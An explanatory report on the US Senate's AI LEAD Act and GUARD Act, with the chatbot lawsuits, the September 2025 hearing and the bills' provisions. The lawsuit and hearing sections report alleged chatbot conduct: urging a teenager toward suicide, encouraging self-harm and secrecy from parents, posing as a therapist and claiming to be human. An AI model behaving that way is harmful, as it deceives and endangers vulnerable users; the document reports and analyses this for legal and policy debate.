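# The AI LEAD Act and the GUARD Act: US Senate bills on chatbot liability and minors, 2025–2026

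## The lawsuits and the Senate hearing of September 2025

US senators of both parties introduced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) and the GUARD Act (S. 3062) in the autumn of 2025, after parents had sued the makers of AI chatbots over the deaths and injuries of their children. The AI LEAD Act, from Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would let people sue in federal court over harm from an AI system, much as they can sue the maker of a faulty car. The GUARD Act, from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would bar minors from AI companions (chatbots that simulate a personal or emotional relationship) and require companies to check users' ages. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026.

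Three lawsuits form the background to both bills. A parent from each case testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025. All three had sued under product liability law, which developed around cars, tools and household goods. It was unsettled whether that law applies to chatbots.

### Product liability and software

Product liability law lets people injured by a defective product recover damages from those who made or sold it. A design-defect claim alleges that a flaw in the product's design makes every copy unreasonably dangerous. The plaintiff must often prove that there was a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer one that the maker could have adopted. A failure-to-warn claim alleges that adequate warnings or instructions would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Plaintiffs can bring either claim under negligence, which requires them to show that the maker was careless, or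 under strict liability, which makes the maker liable for harm from a defective product even if it took all possible care. In both cases they must prove that the defect caused the harm, which is hard when a child's distress may have several sources.

Strict liability also requires a "product". Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida reviewed the law on this point in her ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the first of the three suits. The legal treatise that Florida follows gives a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products. Courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products, so suits that blamed violence on a video game or on Dungeons & Dragons books failed. Courts have split on apps. A California state court found in 2023 that Facebook is closer to a service, while a federal court in the same state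 let claims over the features of social media platforms go ahead. A Florida trial court had held that the Lyft app was a product in a pedestrian's suit alleging that the app had distracted the driver who hit them.

The companies could raise two further defences. If a chatbot's replies are protected speech, the First Amendment may prevent a court from awarding damages for their effects. Section 230, a 1996 law, shields online services from most liability for content that others supply. Because a chatbot composes its own replies, the lawyers in the Texas suit, *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2024), argued that the app was an "information content provider", the statute's term for whoever creates or develops the material. A company could answer that users write some of the characters, but the plaintiffs argue that even those characters run mainly on the company's programming and training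 data.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia, a Florida mother and lawyer, filed the earliest of the three suits on 22 October 2024. Her son Sewell Setzer III had died by suicide that February, aged 14. She sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The company's app, Character.AI, lets users talk with AI "Characters" presented as fictional people, celebrities or invented figures. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project represented Garcia in the original complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024). Her claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.

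Garcia alleges that Sewell began using the app in April 2023 and was addicted to it within a couple of months. He had romantic and sexual exchanges with Characters from the television series *Game of Thrones* and also talked with one that presented itself as a licensed therapist. He grew withdrawn and quit his school basketball team. A human therapist, unaware of the app, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and suspected social media. Moments before his death, Sewell asked a Character what it would think if he came "home right now", and the reply urged him to.

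Google was a defendant because Shazeer and De Freitas had developed an earlier conversational model there, which Google declined to release. They left in 2021 to found the startup. In August 2024 Google rehired them in a $2.7 billion deal that included a licence to the startup's technology. Google says it neither made nor distributed the app. Michigan Public (2024) reported that after the Texas suit Google stressed that it is a separate company from the startup.

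The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case. A judge deciding such a motion takes the plaintiff's alleged facts as true and decides only whether they would support a valid claim. In May 2025 she let every claim but one proceed. Her central holding was that Character.AI is a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects" in the app, but not where they arise from ideas or expressions within it. She treated the lack of age checks and reporting tools, users' inability to exclude indecent content, and the Characters' human mannerisms as matters of design. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of those alleged defects.

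That line is harder to draw for a chatbot than for the Lyft app. An age check is plainly design, and a remark about suicide plainly content. But Garcia also objects to Characters that stutter, write "Uhm" and insist that they are real people, and those features are harder to classify because they reach the user as text.

Conway's ruling on free speech was narrower than many headlines implied. The company compared its Characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court has protected as speech. She answered that the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, generates a chatbot's text.) She was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage". But she accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, so the defence remained available later in the case. Her order does not mention Section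 230.

She also found that the defendants owed a duty of care because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control. She allowed the claims against Google to proceed on the theories that it had supplied a component of the app and that it had knowingly assisted the startup. She dismissed one claim, intentional infliction of emotional distress, because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law and, in any case, was directed at Sewell rather than his mother. Nobody had yet proved that the app was defective or that it caused his death.

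Character.AI said in response that it cares deeply about its users' safety. Its lawyers had warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry, the Free Speech Center reported. The free-speech group FIRE, in its write-up *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis cursory and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. This objection has some merit, since the older cases over games and books in Conway's survey mostly went against the plaintiffs. The law professor Eric Goldman was unsure where such rulings lead, and wrote in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins might give plaintiffs false hope, or that their lawyers might end up extinguishing the industry. The court refused permission for an early appeal in July 2025, so no higher court took up the dispute at that point (McWaters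 and Stubblefield, 2026, *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*). In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle multiple families' suits, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings.

### The Texas families and Raine v. OpenAI

The same two legal organisations filed the Texas suit on 9 December 2024 for two families, whom the court papers identify only by initials. The children were 17 and 11. The older boy's mother later testified in the Senate as Jane Doe. Her lawyers pleaded a design defect and a failure to warn. They argued that a safer design was "manifestly feasible" at negligible extra cost, the terms lawyers use to argue that a reasonable alternative design existed. They also asked the court to order the app taken offline until the company had fixed the defects.

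This case faced a different obstacle, an arbitration clause in Character.AI's terms of service that sends disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court. The parents argued that the clause could not bind children, but they agreed to let an arbitrator decide that point, saying the defendants had left them "no practical choice", according to MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025). In April 2025, Judge Roy Payne issued a brief order granting the companies' request to arbitrate, MLex reported in *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025). One of the two children returned to court that October after an arbitrator found that the clause did not cover the claims, Mealey's reported in *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025).

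Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam, 16, had died by suicide in April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, lists the firm Edelson PC and the Tech Justice Law Project as their lawyers. The Tech Justice Law Project is the only organisation that took part in all three suits. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represented Garcia and both Texas families, is not listed.

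The Raines sued for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that OpenAI rushed out GPT-4o, the model Adam used, over the objections of its own safety team, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *From homework help to suicide planning* (2025). They also allege that OpenAI had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm. This allegation helps a design-defect claim because it points to an alternative the company already had. The day the suit was filed, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve. The company wrote that its top priority was "making sure ChatGPT doesn't make a hard moment worse", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

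By mid-September, the judge in one case had called a chatbot app a product for some purposes, a second case had gone to arbitration, and the third had been filed three weeks earlier.

### The hearing

Hawley chaired the hearing of the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, and Durbin sat as the subcommittee's senior Democrat. The official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025).

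Doe, who had not spoken publicly before, testified first. She said that her son, who has autism, downloaded Character.AI in 2023, when Apple's store rated it for ages 12 and up. Within months he had panic attacks, lost 20 pounds and began to harm himself. She had set screen-time limits and parental controls, and he had no social media. She found conversations in which the app's chatbots encouraged the self-harm, advised him to hide it from his parents and described killing them as an understandable response to the screen-time limits. He was living in a residential treatment centre when she testified.

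Doe (2025) told the senators that when she sued, Character.AI forced the family into arbitration, citing a contract her son supposedly signed at 15 that capped the company's liability at $100. She said the company then refused to take part in the arbitration, and later compelled the boy to give a deposition against the advice of his mental health team. Hawley described the $100 as an offer, and she agreed, though a liability cap is not a settlement offer. Belanger (2025) reported in *After child's trauma, chatbot maker allegedly forced mom to arbitration* that Character.AI denied having offered $100 or asserted a $100 limit. Doe asked Congress for safety testing and independent certification before release, and for families' right to go to court.

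Garcia said that she had never seen her son's final messages because the company claimed them as trade secrets, an account that Character.AI also disputes. Her written statement, Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, makes six requests:

- protect state product liability and consumer protection law;
- prohibit "romantic or sensual" chatbot outputs to children;
- require age assurance, safety testing and crisis protocols;
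- give parents access to their children's data;
- make clear that the First Amendment is no defence for child exploitation through AI products;
- continue investigating the industry.

In answer to a question she went further and asked for age verification that would keep everyone under 18 off chatbots.

Raine testified that ChatGPT had begun as a homework helper and become his son's closest companion. By his count, it mentioned suicide 1,275 times over six months, six times as often as Adam did. He said that it had discouraged Adam from leaving a sign that might have led his family to step in. Senator Amy Klobuchar noted that, according to Raine's written testimony, ChatGPT had also referred Adam to a suicide hotline several times. The referrals suggest that the system had some safeguards, but they also support the family's argument that it could recognise the danger and carried on. Raine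 demanded that OpenAI guarantee ChatGPT's safety or withdraw GPT-4o. He called parental controls "the very, very minimum" and did not want a chatbot talking that way to a 20-year-old either, a concern that an age limit alone would not meet.

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, gave the hearing's most quoted figures. The group's national polling found that three in four teenagers had used AI companions and that 37 percent of parents knew their children were using AI. The first figure includes any teenager who has ever tried a companion, and the second covers AI in general, so the gap between them does not measure how many parents are unaware of companion use. Neither figure measures how many children are harmed.

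Torney also reported tests of Meta AI, the assistant inside Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook, from accounts posing as 14-year-olds. Only about one in five conversations with obvious references to suicide produced appropriate help. Such tests show how a system will respond when provoked, but not how often real teenagers get the same replies. In later written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media* (2025), Torney said outside evidence is scarce partly because platforms' terms of service make independent testing legally risky. He asked for age assurance, limits on AI companions for under-18s, mandatory safety testing, a liability framework, and freedom for states to make their own AI rules.

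Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association offered a reason teenagers might be especially vulnerable. Around puberty, he said, the brain becomes hypersensitive to social feedback before the capacity for self-restraint has matured, and a chatbot that agrees with nearly everything supplies that feedback without limit. Using chatbots also takes time from friendships, whose small conflicts help adolescents learn empathy and compromise. When pressed on long-term effects, he said much more research was needed because the technology is so new. He wanted chatbots to remind users often that they are not human, and he wanted to ban them from posing as therapists. He also said the problem lies in the programming and "not the content", which is close to the distinction Conway had drawn in May.

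No company testified. Hawley said he had asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to come or send someone, but Meta and the other companies he invited declined (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). The parents spoke under oath, but nobody at the hearing contested their claims about what had harmed their children. Altman had published an article on teen safety that morning, which Hawley dismissed. Two days after the hearing, Hawley demanded chatbot policy documents from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025).

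The senators talked mostly about lawsuits. Blumenthal, a sponsor of the separate Kids Online Safety Act, compared AI to a toaster or a car and rejected the defence that a chatbot is a service. No witness said yes when Klobuchar asked whether anyone favoured preventing states from regulating AI. Hawley closed by saying that the companies would not change "until they are subject to a jury", and said he had already introduced legislation to let victims sue. Durbin, a former trial lawyer, had announced his plan for the AI LEAD Act in his opening remarks. The bill would create a federal cause of action (a legal ground for suing) against AI companies for harm from their systems, and he wanted to talk to Hawley about it.

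## The AI LEAD Act: a federal right to sue over harm from AI

Durbin and Hawley introduced their bill on 29 September 2025, thirteen days after the hearing. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), every AI system would count as a product, and people harmed by one could sue its maker in federal court. This would settle nationwide a question that Judge Conway had answered only in part, and for only one app. The bill relies on lawsuits and the threat of them, with no licensing scheme, mandatory tests or age limit. Its effect therefore depends largely on its definitions and on what a claimant has to prove.

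### What counts as an AI system, a design and a harm

The AI LEAD Act defines an AI system as any software, data system, application, tool or utility that can make or facilitate predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions toward a set objective. The system must also use machine learning, a statistical or symbolic model, or "other algorithmic or computational methods". That last phrase brings in a great deal of ordinary software. The definition covers ChatGPT, satnavs, spam filters and arguably a spreadsheet that forecasts sales.

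A developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system. A deployer is anyone who uses or operates one, for personal or commercial purposes or on behalf of others, so the definition, taken literally, includes a child using a chatbot at home.

The definition of "design" covers the choice of training data, training, testing, auditing and fine-tuning, as well as "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system. Language models learn their behaviour from data, so a company sued over a cruel or seductive reply could plausibly argue that nobody designed the reply. The definition blocks most of that defence. The drafting is untidy, though, because the definition starts from "intended or known" characteristics, and a defendant would ask how a behaviour can be both unexpected and known.

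The bill's definition of "harm" includes the injury, illness, death and damage to other property usually covered in product cases. It also includes financial and reputational injury, mental anguish, emotional distress and any distortion of someone's behaviour that a reasonable person would find "highly offensive". Relatives could recover for losses that follow from any of these, such as the loss of a family member's companionship. Lanphear (2025), a Reed Smith lawyer writing on a product liability defence blog, asks what behavioural distortion is and how anyone would prove it. Judges know the "highly offensive" test from privacy cases, but they would have to decide how it applies to a change in behaviour.

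### Four grounds for suing a developer

Section 101 sets out four grounds of liability: careless design, inadequate warning, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a defective product. The claimant must prove, on the balance of probabilities, at least one ground and that the failing was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough to carry legal responsibility.

An invented case shows how they differ. A mother in California sues over a role-play app that her 14-year-old daughter used. For four months the girl spent her evenings chatting with a character that posed as her boyfriend. When she wrote that she was cutting herself, the character urged her to keep it secret, and she ended up in hospital. The company promised on the app's store page that it screened every chat for self-harm. It had built a filter that detects such messages and shows a crisis line,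 but its engineers had switched the filter off in role-play mode because it interrupted the stories.

**Careless design.** The mother must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care in designing the app, that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, and that omitting this alternative made the app not reasonably safe. The disabled filter is a very strong example of such an alternative. The company would argue that the filter also interrupted harmless fiction, or that the girl was already ill and would have hurt herself anyway.

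If the court found the design "manifestly unreasonable", the mother would not need to show an alternative design. The bill does not define that phrase, as the law firm Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out. A sexual role-play character marketed to young children might qualify, but a general-purpose app with a weak filter probably would not.

The mother might also try to prove the defect from circumstances alone. The bill allows this if the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not caused entirely by something else. The rule suits a case like a bottle exploding on a shelf, but it would do little for her, because self-harm among teenagers long predates chatbots. Lanphear adds that what a large model "ordinarily" does depends on its training data, guardrails and the user's prompt. She also thinks the bill is looser than the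 usual state rule, which requires claimants to exclude other reasonable causes.

Safety laws could help her more. If a product breaks an applicable safety statute or regulation, the court must treat it as defective with respect to the risks that the rule addresses. Compliance counts only as evidence in the company's favour. The provision is not limited to federal rules, so a court might apply California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, which requires protocols for suicidal users. With the filter off, the company could lose on defect and be able to contest only causation. Lanphear calls the provision "biased", but its wording closely follows section 4 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 legal treatise, so her objection is partly to existing doctrine.

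**Inadequate warning.** The mother argues that the company should have warned families about emotional dependence and the risk of self-harm. She must prove that the company knew of the risk or should have foreseen it when the app left its control. A developer need not warn of a risk that is open and obvious to an ordinary user, but the bill presumes that no risk is obvious to a user under 18. The company could try to rebut that presumption, for instance by showing that this girl already knew of the risk. Causation may be harder for the mother to prove, because she has to persuade the court that a warning would have changed what happened. Her testimony that she would have deleted the app if warned would matter a great deal.

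The mother could sue for **breach of express warranty** because the factual promise about screening on the store page was false in role-play mode. She would not have to prove carelessness, but she would have to link the broken promise to the injury, perhaps by showing that she allowed the download because of that promise. Her claim would be much weaker if it rested on a vaguer slogan such as "fun for teens."

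**Strict liability.** Finally, she can argue that the app was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when the company distributed it. Months of careful testing would be no defence. The company also could not avoid liability because the girl ignored a rule that users must be adults, if that was reasonably foreseeable, since the bill covers foreseeable misuse as well as use.

The design and strict-liability claims both depend on the product's condition at sale or distribution. This is difficult to apply to chatbots because companies change them constantly, and the bill does not make clear whether each update is a new distribution. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive addresses this more directly. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it makes producers strictly liable even for defects that arise from a system's learning after deployment.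 It also presumes a defect when the claimant shows damage and the producer withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose. The AI LEAD Act has no such presumption, though one could help a family that cannot inspect the model.

### Alternative designs and strict liability

The mother in the example can point to a safer design, but other claimants may not be able to. For them, it matters whether the alternative-design requirement also applies to strict liability.

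The requirement applies to claims that a defective design made the product unreasonably dangerous, "as described in subsection (a)(1)". That subsection covers only careless design. Strict liability appears in subsection (a)(4) and has its own rules in section 101(d), which do not mention alternative designs. On a plain reading, a claimant could win a strict liability claim without proving that a safer design existed.

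A company would have two decent answers. First, the words "unreasonably dangerous" appear in the strict-liability ground but not in the careless-design ground, so the cross-reference may be a drafting slip. Second, if strict liability requires neither carelessness nor an alternative design, few claimants would have reason to bring the harder careless-design claim, and courts are wary of readings that make a provision nearly useless.

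The sponsors' section-by-section summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, lists the four kinds of claim but does not mention alternative designs. The history of the wording does not settle the matter either, because Durbin and Hawley's bill borrows from two treatises. "Defective condition unreasonably dangerous" comes from section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a 1965 treatise that based its test on what an ordinary consumer would expect. The alternative-design wording comes from the 1998 treatise that followed it. CALI's textbook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* describes the later version as controversial, partly because it appeared to turn alternative design from useful evidence into a requirement. Pennsylvania's highest court declined to adopt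 the later version.

The plain reading is stronger because the cross-reference is explicit and strict liability has its own subsection, but a court might not adopt it. The bill does not define "defective condition", so a federal judge would have to look elsewhere for its meaning, and one who used the 1998 treatise would bring back the alternative-design requirement. The plain reading would also have a disadvantage for claimants. They could not use the circumstantial inference or the design rule on safety laws in a strict-liability claim, because both also refer to subsection (a)(1).

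### Deployers, contracts and courts

A deployer becomes liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system, or if it intentionally misuses the system and the misuse causes the harm. A substantial modification is a deliberate change to the system's purpose, function, design or use that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. A business that licenses a chatbot and uses it as intended is not normally liable as a developer.

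A deployer loses that protection if the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise unable to answer for the harm. Suppose a games website had licensed the role-play chatbot from a start-up that then went bankrupt. The mother could sue the website for whatever the start-up would have owed, even if the website had not changed the chatbot. The website could seek repayment from the start-up but may recover little. If the developer is in court and able to pay, the judge must release a deployer that did nothing wrong if the deployer asks.

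Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before making their systems available there. The Attorney General would keep a public register of these agents and could seek a court order against a developer that failed to appoint one. Registration makes a company easier to sue but does not ensure that it pays, a problem that the rule on stand-in deployers addresses.

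The bill also prohibits terms of service that waive any right, proscribe any forum or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability for AI harm. A similar prohibition covers contracts between developers and deployers. A low cap on damages would almost certainly be unenforceable. It is less clear whether the bill would invalidate arbitration clauses, like the one that took Jane Doe's case out of court. The bill does not mention arbitration, and the Supreme Court expects Congress to speak clearly when it overrides the federal law that protects such clauses. Families would still have a good argument, because a clause that keeps them out of court proscribes a forum in the ordinary sense.

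The AI LEAD Act would allow lawsuits by individuals, their legal representatives, classes of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General. (The GUARD Act gives families no right to sue.) Courts could award damages, restitution and legal fees and order a company to change its conduct. The US Attorney General could also seek civil penalties, for which the bill sets no amount. The bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but its list of who may sue omits businesses.

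Claimants have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. For minors, the four years don't start until they turn 18, so the 14-year-old in the example could sue until she was 22. Her mother's own claim, such as one for the loss of her daughter's companionship, would not be extended.

The law would apply to any suit filed after enactment, regardless of when the harm occurred. It would not automatically cover a suit already under way, such as Garcia's.

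### What the bill would add to state law

Injured people can already sue over AI under state law, as the families did. The suits over health-related AI discussed in the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* also rest mainly on state statutes and common law. In *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, the policy group Public Knowledge doubts that Congress needs to act, because existing product liability law may already cover these harms.

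State law may already treat a chatbot as a product, but a claimant cannot count on it. The host of the blog that published Lanphear's article says the majority rule in US courts is that electronic data is not a product in strict-liability cases, though Lanphear notes that recent decisions have started to go the other way. The question was still unsettled in October 2026, when New Jersey legislators introduced a bill to class chatbots as consumer products and make providers liable even if they had taken all reasonable care (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). The AI LEAD Act would settle the question in every state at once. It would also add the ban on waivers, the rule on stand-in deployers, and more reliable compensation for purely financial or emotional harm, which state product law often restricts. Lanphear believes a uniform federal law on the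 substance of product liability would be unprecedented. A filibuster blocked an attempt in the 1980s.

The bill would displace state law only where the two conflict, and it would let states enact stronger protections that fit its principles of harm prevention, accountability and transparency. California could keep SB 243 and AB 316. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) describes AB 316 as addressing "autonomy" defences, in which a company blames the AI's independent behaviour.

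Two defences from the earlier lawsuits would remain available. One is immunity under Section 230, which can block federal civil claims as well as state ones. The bill does not mention Section 230, so a company could still invoke it where users had written the harmful material. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), instead reads the bill as ruling out this immunity because it labels AI systems as products.

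The First Amendment is the other. Durbin and Hawley included a finding that their framework operates "without implicating expressive speech", but a congressional finding cannot settle a constitutional question. Their bill also has no exception for ideas and expressions like Conway's. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh objected to letting juries decide whether a work portrays suicide too favourably, and gave *Romeo and Juliet* as an example. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warned in the same article that leaving chatbot output unprotected would let the government restrict it by viewpoint. Matthew Bergman, who founded the Social Media Victims Law Center, rejected her argument, saying that the output is statistical correlation and does not convey anyone's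 thoughts. The law professor Mary Anne Franks pointed out that even genuine speech can lack protection, as threats and incitement do. Volokh's argument has most force against claims based on a character's words, and little force against claims based on a filter that the company switched off or a false promise on a store page.

### Supporters and critics

Twelve organisations endorsed the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. They include the children's group Fairplay, the AI company Bria and the trial lawyers' association, the American Association for Justice. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which had represented families in the chatbot suits, also endorsed it. The Law Center said the bill would protect children "while maintaining American competitiveness". Lawyers who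 bring these cases would benefit from a law that makes them easier to win and lets courts award fees, though that does not make their argument wrong.

Supporters mainly argue that companies have a reason to prevent injuries before release if they must pay for the ones they cause. Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car that injures a child, whose parents can then sue the maker. Adam Billen of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said that Congress had made a critical mistake by shielding social media companies under Section 230 and should not repeat it. The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* went further and claimed that consumers currently have "no clear path to accountability." That fairly described the uncertainty, but Garcia's claims had already survived a motion to dismiss.

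Critics object to the bill's breadth. Lanphear focuses on its vague categories of harm, and the definition of an AI system is open to the same objection. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *A.I. LEAD Act* defends a general duty of reasonable care on the ground that detailed safety instructions would soon be out of date. That is a good reason to keep the duty general, but it does not explain why a bill prompted by chatbots should also cover spreadsheets. Supporters can add that damages require proof of a defect, a careless act or a broken promise. This requirement would defeat many weak claims, though often only after a company had paid to defend itself.

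Barnes & Thornburg also sees due process and fairness problems in applying the law to past conduct. The EU took a more cautious approach, applying its directive only to products marketed after 9 December 2026, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). But limiting the US law to future conduct would leave the families whose cases prompted the bill unable to sue under it. The Supreme Court has sometimes allowed Congress to impose new civil liability for past conduct. It upheld a law requiring coal companies to pay miners who had left the industry before the law passed, but struck down another retroactive liability law in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998). Negligence claims would surprise companies least, since state law already required reasonable care. Strict liability and civil penalties for past conduct are harder to defend, and they can't be justified as incentives, because a law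 can't change design decisions that companies have already made.

The most common objection is that the bill would hurt innovation. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* argues that companies would spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their tools instead of keeping the United States ahead in AI. Two other articles discuss AI liability in general. In AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that relying heavily on tort law is premature while social norms around AI are still forming. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, answered that stopping states from regulating, as Frazier proposed, could replace emerging accountability with a regulatory vacuum. In a one-page Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the bill's sponsors reply that it does not prescribe how companies must develop their systems and holds them accountable only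 for the results. Engineers can therefore choose their methods, but they have to guess what a jury will later find reasonable. Bria's endorsement praised the bill for creating "clear, transparent standards for responsible development", but the bill does not create such standards.

Small developers and open-source projects, whose models anyone can download and alter, face the greatest risk from the bill. Public Knowledge argues that an occasional judgment could be a mere nuisance to OpenAI, while a small team could not survive one. But it misreads the bill as requiring developers to prove that they adopted a safer design or that none existed, when the burden of proof is on the claimant. It also warns that developers would be strictly liable for unforeseeable uses, but the bill excludes such liability.

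Even so, the underlying worry is sound, and the bill's definition of substantial modification adds to it. A developer is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, but the term covers only changes that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. Open-source developers authorise changes through their licences and expect people to make them. They could therefore have less protection than a company that forbids all alterations. An exemption for changes that a developer permitted but did not make would address much of this concern, but the bill does not include one.

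## The GUARD Act: barring minors from AI companions

The GUARD Act would bar minors from AI companions altogether, a more direct approach than the AI LEAD Act's. Hawley was circulating a draft within a month of the parents' testimony, according to Axios' *Hawley circulating draft AI chatbot bill* (2025). He introduced it as S. 3062 on 28 October 2025, with Blumenthal and four other senators. (Two unrelated bills, S. 2544 and H.R. 2978, are also called the GUARD Act.) By the following spring, Hawley's bill had 19 cosponsors, including Durbin. The Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on 30 April 2026, after a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry", as Hawley described it in Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*. The committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley, reported the bill to the full Senate on 11 May.

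Before the committee approved the bill, Hawley replaced the entire text he had introduced with a substitute that narrowed the age checks and the criminal offences but raised the fines. The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) prints both versions, with the original struck out.

### What changed between the two versions

| | Introduced, October 2025 | Reported, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI companion | A chatbot designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, companionship, therapy or other emotional or interpersonal interaction | A chatbot that simulates "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction", and either shows lasting affection, engages with the user's emotional disclosures, or keeps up a persona and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity |
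| Who needs an account and an age check | Users of every chatbot | Users of companions |
| Accounts frozen at the start | All chatbot accounts | Companion accounts |
| Proof of age | Government ID or another reliable commercial method | Also bank, operating-system and app-store records based on verified ID |
| Notice that the bot is not human | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation |
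| Sexual-content offence | The chatbot "poses a risk" of drawing minors into sexually explicit conduct | The chatbot engages minors in such conduct, or describes, simulates or shows it to them erotically |
| Self-harm and violence offence | Encouraging, promoting or coercing, whatever the user's age | Soliciting, inducing or coercing minors |
| Maximum fine | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| US Attorney General | Could issue subpoenas and any necessary regulations | No subpoena power in the bill; regulations cannot add new requirements |

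Both versions would take effect 180 days after enactment. On that day, companies would have to freeze the covered accounts until each owner passed an age check. Character.AI alone had more than 20 million monthly users in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), so even the narrower freeze could temporarily lock out many adults.

Companies could not accept a typed birth date as proof of age, or the fact that a user shares an internet address with a known adult. The rewritten bill dropped a rule that would have required every user to undergo every kind of check a company used. The new version's list of accepted proofs ends with "any other commercially reasonable method", which might include estimating someone's age from a photograph. Companies would have to repeat the checks "periodically", but neither version sets an interval. They could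 collect only the data they needed, could not share or sell it, and could keep it only as long as reasonably necessary.

The ban requires a company to shut out only those users whom its age check identifies as minors. If a 15-year-old passes a reasonable check with a parent's app-store account, the company has not broken the ban. The think tank ITIF objects in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) that young people can easily get round many verification methods. Such evasion would weaken the protection for children without making companies liable.

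Both versions of the GUARD Act impose some duties on every public chatbot. A chatbot must disclose that it is not human and must not claim otherwise when a user asks. It may not pose as a licensed therapist, doctor or lawyer, as a Character.AI chatbot allegedly did with Sewell Setzer. It must also tell users regularly that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. The rewrite dropped a requirement to remind users every 30 minutes that they are talking to a machine, although Prinstein had asked senators for frequent reminders.

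The two criminal offences also cover every chatbot, and carry fines but no prison term. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company acted "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact" that its chatbot behaved in the prohibited way. A company that left its app running after reading complaints that it urged children to cut themselves would be in serious danger of conviction, but one that had tested carefully and missed the problem would not. The first version's wording about risk was much broader, since almost any general language model poses some risk of giving a child a sexual reply.

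The US Attorney General could seek civil penalties for breaches of the age-check, disclosure and ban provisions. State attorneys general could sue only for injunctions. Both versions preserve state laws that protect users at least as well as the bill does.

Neither version lets families sue. A parent in Garcia's position would still have to sue under state law, or under the AI LEAD Act if Congress passed it. Under the AI LEAD Act's rule on safety statutes, a family might use a violation of the GUARD Act to show that a chatbot was defective.

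### Three products under the two definitions

Under the first version, every student using a homework assistant that answers high-school questions in any subject would have needed a verified account, whether or not the assistant was a companion. A 14-year-old without ID could have lost access to a tool that the bill did not ban. Before the vote, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that a phrase like "good question" might make the assistant a companion, because the definition covered anything designed to "facilitate" interpersonal interaction. That reading stretched the definition, but a cautious company might have worried about it.

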